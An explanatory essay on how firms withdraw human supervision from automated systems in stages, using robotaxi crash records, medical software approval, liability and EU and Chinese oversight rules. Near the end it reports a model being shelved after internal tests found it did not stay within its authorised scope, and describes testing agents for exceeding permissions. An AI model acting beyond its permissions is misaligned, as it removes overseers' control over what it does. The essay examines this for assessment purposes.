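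Random audits partly answer this objection because they show people ordinary work as well as suspicious cases. A firm can also have each reviewer do a few whole jobs a month without the system and explain a randomly chosen output they approved. Both take time that the checker was supposed to save, so the firm should include those hours in the cost of supervision.

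## Withdrawing supervision in stages

Even with cheaper checks, a firm has to decide when it can stop checking. It can do this in stages, by withdrawing people from the safest cases first, monitoring the results, and putting people back if the results are bad.

| Stage | What the system does | Evidence for moving on | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Produces answers that nobody acts on | Error rate on the firm's own cases, by type of error | A new version or a new kind of case |
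| Full supervision | Acts once a person approves, or with a person ready to take over | Error rate before correction already meets the target | Reviewers correct more than they used to |
| Unsupervised work in a narrow operating domain | Acts alone on a stated set of cases | Audits and outcomes stay within the target | One severe error, or too many minor ones |
| Remote assistance | Acts alone but can ask for help | Staff can answer in time in the worst hour | Long waits, or errors that triggered no request |
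| Expansion | Takes on one new condition at a time | Results from the new condition alone | Failures that come with the new condition |

The order can vary. Driverless taxis, for example, had remote staff from their first unsupervised rides.

### From silent trial to unsupervised work

In a silent trial, the system handles real cases as they arrive, while staff do the job as usual without seeing its answers. Suppose the refund agent records what it would do with each of the day's 1,000 refunds. At the error rates assumed earlier, the agent gets about 7 wrong and the staff about 25, so they disagree on up to 32. If the company treats the staff's answers as correct, the agent will appear to make up to 32 errors instead of 7. So someone has to settle each disagreement and recheck a sample of the refunds where both agree, because both may have misread the same rule.

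A silent trial can collect thousands of cases at little extra cost, since staff are already doing the work. It should run long enough to include seasonal changes, such as the returns that follow Christmas. Its main weakness is that the system's answers have no consequences. A silent refund agent never has to handle a customer's angry reply to its letter, and silent driving software never has to recover from its own bad steering. The method suits jobs that end with one answer, such as reading a scan, better than jobs with many steps.

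Under full supervision, the system's actions take effect, but customers see only the errors that reviewers miss. The company should therefore use the error rate before correction to decide whether to reduce supervision.

The first unsupervised cases should be ones where errors do little harm and can be reversed. The refund company could start with refunds under $50 to the card used for the purchase. The agent then doesn't need to handle bank details, and ordinary software can block it from seeing them.

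Reducing supervision takes far more evidence than restoring it. The company allows one leak of bank details in 24,000 refunds. Suppose it later lets the agent handle refunds that involve bank details. If the agent only just met the limit, it would have a 4% chance of leaking any in its first 1,000 such refunds. If a leak does occur that early, the company should restore full checking and investigate, without waiting for a second one.

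Restoring supervision also requires people who can still do the work. A company that dismissed its reviewers a year ago may no longer have any.

### Watching for drift

Drift is a gradual change in a system's inputs or results after deployment. A firm can often detect drift first in the inputs, because it can track them without knowing the right answers. If the agent normally refers 100 of its 1,000 daily refunds to staff, chance alone would push the number above 130 on about one day in a thousand. A day with 140 referrals is worth investigating, even though the cause may be harmless, such as a new form.

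A system can also get worse while its inputs look the same. If the company changes its refund policy and the agent keeps applying the old one, only a comparison with correct answers will show the problem. Random audits provide that comparison, but in some jobs the correct answer isn't known until much later. A breast screening programme may wait two years to learn which cancers its software helped to miss, so it also has to watch earlier signals, such as the share of women recalled.

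Frequent checks produce false alarms. If each weekly audit has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. The firm can set a low threshold for a closer look and a higher one for an automatic return to supervision. It should write both thresholds down in advance, because after a good year a manager will explain away a bad month.

A new version of the model should go through its own silent trial. This is easier than the first trial because the old version is still doing the job.

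### Taking the driver out of a Waymo

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, has the longest record of withdrawing supervision from cars. It tested for about a decade, mostly with a person at the wheel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, gives the dates of its later launches in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Phoenix got the first driverless service open to the public, in 2020. Waymo added San Francisco two years later and Los Angeles the year after that, then started on a small scale in Austin in 2024. In Phoenix, its cars drove about 74,000 miles with no human driver in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024.

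Waymo expanded by type of road as well as by city. Its robotaxis began using California freeways only in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Freeways have no pedestrian crossings and few junctions, but a mistake at 65 miles an hour does much more harm than one at city speeds. By November 2026 Waymo operated in 15 American cities. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes Waymo's usual steps as trials on closed courses followed by phased testing on public roads.

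### What the crash record shows

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. They were in about 183 crashes that injured anyone, while average human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance on similar streets. About 3 of Waymo's crashes caused serious injuries, compared with about 58 for the human drivers. The table shows the main types of injury crash, regardless of who was at fault.

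| Type of crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Rear-end crashes fell by about half, much less than most other types, and now make up almost half of all Waymo crashes. In many of them, another driver probably hit the Waymo, and Waymo's software can do little to prevent that. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found that the Waymo was standing still in 82 of the 186 Waymo crashes reported in Los Angeles County so far that year.

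Waymo did this analysis itself, and some of its choices favour the cars. It raised the human figure for injury crashes because about 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without that correction, human drivers would have had about 696 injury crashes, and the reduction would still be 74%, down from 82%.

IIHS made an independent comparison using data from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes across all companies qualified. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small.

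Waymo's own page shows 90% fewer injury crashes for San Francisco. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and kinds of crash. But Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times its benchmark for Phoenix. This is partly because Waymo adjusts the benchmark for the streets its cars use most. Buyers should ask how much of a large percentage reduction comes from the benchmark.

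Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so their safety record can't be extended to other places. Zipper's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) argues that nobody knows yet. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, calls Waymo's claims overstated and expects that the net effect at scale won't be known for years. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* disagrees, but concedes that the analysis would be more credible if outsiders did it. The IIHS study has since provided some outside analysis.

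The group Impact NYC claims that Waymo's cars have a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's for-hire vehicles. Miller (2026) rejects this. Waymo's cars had about 3 serious crashes in 271 million miles, so the claim is hard to accept unless the group counted serious crashes very differently.

Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. RAND's calculation required 275 million miles without a death. Waymo has now driven nearly that far, but the Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo, two of them within the 271.3 million miles. The Waymo was apparently not at fault in any of the three. At the national rate that RAND used, about three deaths would be expected over that distance. Two deaths are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a tenth of the national average to more than twice it.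 For injuries on mapped city streets, though, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars do better than people.

### Construction zones on the freeway

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and counts only crashes. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Neither incident caused a crash or an injury, so neither would count against Waymo in its comparison. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from all state freeways as an "imminent hazard".

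Similar incidents had happened on 18 May. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo stopped freeway rides in four metropolitan areas that month and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June to correct the software. Waymo returned the cars to freeways in July and expanded their area in August. The DMV says the November incidents occurred despite those corrections and an earlier restriction.

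Freeway miles are a poor measure of whether such a repair worked, because most of them contain no construction. Waymo would need to count the closures its cars encountered. Even 300 closures without a mistake would only put the failure rate below 1%, by the rule of three. At that rate, a fleet that meets ten closures a night could still drive into one about every ten days. Staged closures on a test track can add to the count if they resemble real ones.

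The retreat was narrow. Waymo kept its service on California's surface streets, where it has most of its evidence, and suspended freeway driving in the other states too, although California's order didn't require that. It plans to keep testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel, so its freeway driving will go from unsupervised back to fully supervised. It also filed two recalls, covering closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty*.

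The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo demonstrates "effective corrective actions". People could disagree about whether Waymo has met that condition, so a firm writing its own conditions for return would do better to specify a number of test cases. Returning to service can take months. Waymo also stopped its San Antonio service for five months that year after its cars got stuck on flooded roads.

### Cruise

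Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, went back to human supervision after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 and never resumed driverless service. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the impact as a side collision. The car then pulled over, its usual response to a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet.

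California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The DMV said the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information by not properly disclosing the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later and recalled 950 cars. In 2024 it resumed some driving with people at the wheel, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

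Pulling over is normally the safe thing to do, so a test of ordinary collisions would have favoured it. A firm should test a system's fallback behaviour as carefully as its normal operation, including cases where the system has misunderstood what happened. Cruise's handling of the disclosure also did lasting damage. A regulator can restore a permit after a software repair, but only if it trusts the company to report the next incident truthfully.

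### Tesla's safety monitors

Tesla moved faster, with less published evidence. It launched a limited robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in every car. By February 2026 the company had reported 14 crashes, or about one per 57,000 miles, according to the trade site EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026). The average American driver has about one police-recorded crash per 500,000 miles.

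That comparison is unfair to Tesla, because its reports include minor contacts that few drivers would report to the police. If 22% of the 14 crashes were serious enough for a police report, as IIHS found for other companies, Tesla had about three in 800,000 miles. That is about twice the human rate, but three crashes are too few to tell whether Tesla's cars really crash more often. Electrek makes the more serious objection that each car had a monitor on board to prevent crashes. The record therefore can't show that the cars would be safe without monitors.

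Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026, but the change took longer than the announcement suggested. The independent site Robotaxi Tracker first found signs in August that the whole Austin service was running without them, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026).

In July Tesla claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*), but "notable" has no fixed meaning. A fuller report in October covered 3.1 million miles between 22 January and 18 October, with no injuries or airbag deployments. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* reports Tesla's estimate that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance.

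If that estimate is right, the chance of a clean record at the human rate is about one in 9,000. But UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* reports that Tesla's cars mostly stay on slow streets and avoid highways and the harder parts of each city, and human drivers also injure fewer people per mile on slow streets. The record is even weaker evidence about serious injuries, because at Waymo's human benchmark for Austin, we would expect only about 0.5 serious crashes in 3.1 million miles. It is also weak evidence about safety in rain, because Tesla's cars drove only 113,000 miles in it, and human drivers would have had about 0.3 injury crashes over that distance by Tesla's estimate.

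Tesla widened the operating domain gradually. In early October the Austin service ran until 11 pm. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that later hours had to wait because the cars might run over pets that are hard to see in the dark. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reports that ordinary Tesla cars have run around the clock in Dallas since 11 November with nobody in the driver's seat. Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, opened to the public in Austin in September and in Dallas on 19 November.

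Tesla had 1,507 vehicles registered for driverless use in Texas by mid-November, compared with Waymo's 1,321, although a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers. Tesla has since announced a service in San Antonio. UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio* notes that the company didn't say whether safety operators would be in the cars.

Federal regulators are looking at behaviour that the injury count does not include. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is examining reports that Tesla's robotaxis broke speed limits near schools. It also opened an investigation of the Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). More than a third of Tesla's 3.1 million miles came in the last 18 days of the period, so problems that appear only in winter or after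 months of wear have had little time to show.

### Why some engineers expect people to stay

Koopman (2025), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, predicts that companies will not get rid of human drivers completely this decade, and probably not in the next. He sees the practical task as reducing how long a person has to be involved without making that involvement unsafe. A company has to cut this time enough to make a profit, but if it cuts too much it may not survive a high-profile crash, and Cruise is a fair example of that.

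Koopman's reason is that unusual situations keep turning up. He told Axios' *Future of Mobility* that people can "muddle through a novel situation with high uncertainty", the kind of situation machine learning handles worst. He also rejects the industry's claim that a car asking for advice is still driving itself. Companies answer that the remote worker only advises and the car controls its own movements. The school bus case in Austin supports Koopman on safety, because the car acted on a wrong answer.

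Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot now at George Mason University, has studied remote operation of military drones. She warns that a communication delay or a stressed operator could lead to deaths. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she recalls aircraft accidents in which the crew weren't sure whether they or the computer was in control. A firm that adds remote assistance therefore has to specify who decides in each situation and train people for the handover.

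None of this conflicts with Waymo's crash record, which reflects the combined performance of the cars and their remote staff. The record is evidence for taking the driver out of the car, but not for closing the remote office. Few firms would need to close it, because each ride takes so little staff time. Koopman's forecast would look much less pessimistic if "completely" meant one person for several hundred cars.

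### Permission for medical software

Permits for driverless taxis depend on where and how the car drives, while the FDA first considers whether medical imaging software assists a physician or acts alone. If it assists, the developer commonly has physicians read the same scans with and without it, and shows that they do at least as well with it. Developers of software that acts alone have to test the whole system as clinics will use it, including the staff who take the pictures. The FDA's rule for IDx-DR's category also requires operator training and a protocol that states how large a change to the device could affect its safety.

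A vendor that wants to sell an assisting tool for reading scans without a radiologist needs a new authorisation with new evidence, because this is a new intended use. Years of use by radiologists are of limited help as evidence, because they show how the radiologists and the tool performed together.

Retraining raises a similar problem. An authorisation covers a particular version, and two versions with the same average score can differ in robustness. If every update needed a new application, vendors would put off repairs. Congress therefore passed a law in December 2022 that lets vendors agree change plans with the FDA in advance, and the FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI two years later. The vendor describes the changes it intends to make, their risks and how it will test each one. It can then release a retrained model without a new application if the change stays within the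 plan and the model passes the agreed tests.

For example, a plan might let a vendor retrain a lung nodule detector on new scans as long as its sensitivity falls by no more than one percentage point, both overall and for each type of scanner. The plan should require fresh test scans for each update, so that the vendor can't pick whichever version happens to score well on the old ones. A hospital should ask to see the plan and still give each new version a silent trial.

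### Who pays for a mistake

Works in Progress describes malpractice policies that cover only interpretations of scans that a licensed physician has reviewed and signed. A hospital with such a policy has no cover for mistakes made by software that reports scans alone, even if the FDA has permitted that use and the software makes fewer mistakes than the hospital's radiologists.

Insurers have reason to worry about correlated errors as well as the average error rate. Suppose 1,000 clinics each have a 1% chance of a claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten, and usually between 4 and 16. If all the clinics use the same software and any fault would affect them all, the insurer has a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 1,000. The average is ten in both cases, but 1,000 claims at once could bankrupt the insurer. Physicians are easier to insure because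 they make different mistakes from one another.

The vendor can take on the risk instead. According to Works in Progress, the company behind IDx-DR carries product liability insurance and promises to reimburse clinics for damages caused by the software's misclassifications. This applies only if the clinic used the software as labeled, with eligible adults and good photographs. A clinic that relies on the promise should record that these conditions were met for each patient and check that the vendor could afford to pay.

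A buyer can also judge a system's reliability partly by whether the vendor offers an indemnity. A vendor with good data on the system's errors can price one, while a vendor that refuses any liability for unsupervised use may know less about its product than it implies in its brochure. But a small company may refuse because one claim could ruin it.

### Oversight duties in Europe and China

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article doesn't require a person to approve every output. Oversight has to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so remote assistance or auditing could satisfy the article in some jobs.

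It also says that overseers should remain aware of automation bias. In the mammography experiments, a mild warning about the software's mistakes changed nothing, so a warning in the manual may technically satisfy this duty without helping overseers catch more errors. A firm that plants errors and records how many its overseers correct would have much better evidence that its oversight works.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in products that EU safety law already covered, such as medical devices. An amending law moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Cars come under separate vehicle legislation.

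In December 2023, China's transport ministry issued guidelines that let fully driverless taxis use remote safety staff, with at least one person for every three vehicles. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* attributes the ratio to concern about traffic safety and taxi drivers' jobs, and says that regulators have since loosened it. Under the original ratio, a fleet the size of Waymo's would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of about 70.

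A fixed ratio of staff to cars is easy to inspect and protects against a sudden rise in requests. In Wuhan, a system malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. If each car needed five minutes of help and the staff covered only those cars, one person for every three cars would clear them in about 15 minutes, while one for every 40 would take over three hours. But on an ordinary day, most of the extra staff would have nothing to do. A limit on waiting times would protect the public at lower cost, though inspectors would need the companies' data to enforce it.

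### A release that OpenAI stopped

Developers can also hold back a model because of tests that no regulator asked for. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

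An agent's authorised scope serves the same purpose as an operating domain. Every later stage of withdrawal depends on the agent staying within that scope, because a firm that lets an agent handle small refunds unsupervised assumes that it won't act on large ones. A high success rate on permitted tasks can't make up for going beyond them. A buyer can run the same kind of test by giving an agent tasks that it could finish faster by exceeding its permissions, and counting how often it does so.

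The public account gives no failure rate and no threshold for release, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short.

### Institutions or unreliability

Some people think many systems are ready, but that institutions slow their deployment through licensing rules, insurance, payment systems and habit. Others think these institutions are responding to systems that still fail too often. Both explanations predict that firms will keep human supervisors, so a supervisor's presence doesn't show which is right. Better evidence comes from cases where the same system operates under different rules, or where a rule changes.

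Tesla's robotaxi services in Texas and the San Francisco Bay Area allow a comparison of that kind. Texas law didn't require a person in the car in June 2025, yet Tesla put a monitor in every robotaxi and took until about August 2026 to finish removing them. It still keeps the cars off most highways there. Tesla chose those limits itself, which suggests that it didn't trust the system without them, although fear of lawsuits and bad publicity probably contributed. In the Bay Area, Tesla lacks the permits for a driverless service and its cars have drivers. Permission is clearly a barrier there, but the Texas service suggests that Tesla would have removed the drivers only gradually even if it had the permits.

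China's staffing rule, by contrast, seems to have required more staff than the cars needed, at least in ordinary weeks. After regulators loosened the requirement of one operator for every three vehicles, companies reported many more vehicles per operator. If the cars had needed that many operators, the change would have caused long waits or more accidents. But WeRide increased its vehicles per operator over about two years and credits better software, so the rule wasn't the only limit.

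Timing also helps show whether a restriction is a response to unreliability. California's freeway ban was, since it came after repeated failures and an unsuccessful repair, and Waymo had already stopped freeway rides voluntarily in May. Medicare's requirement that a physician do the final read is older than today's imaging software, so it can't be a response to that software's errors. It would keep a radiologist on every scan Medicare pays for even if the software never failed.

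Another test is work that such rules don't cover. No regulator makes most companies review their code or check an agent's paperwork, yet McKinsey found that only about one organisation in ten was scaling agents in IT or software engineering. Legal barriers can't explain much of that, but unreliability can, and so can slow reorganisation, a different kind of institutional cause. To tell these two causes apart, researchers would need to know how many hours staff spend correcting agents. Europe will provide a further test, because the oversight duties in Article 14 don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. If European firms are as slow before the duties apply as afterwards, Article 14 isn't the cause.

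The evidence suggests that unreliability in rare conditions is currently the main limit on deploying self-driving cars, since companies restrict their cars more than the law requires. In radiology, unreliability and the requirement for human oversight both limit deployment, and removing only one would change little. Even if the software were reliable, insurers would still pay only when a radiologist read the scan, and without that rule, hospitals would still need radiologists wherever the software lost accuracy.

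A firm can ask its managers which cases they would release from supervision tomorrow if every outside rule disappeared. If they would release none, the firm should spend its money on the system and its tests. If they would release half, it already has evidence worth taking to the regulator or the insurer.
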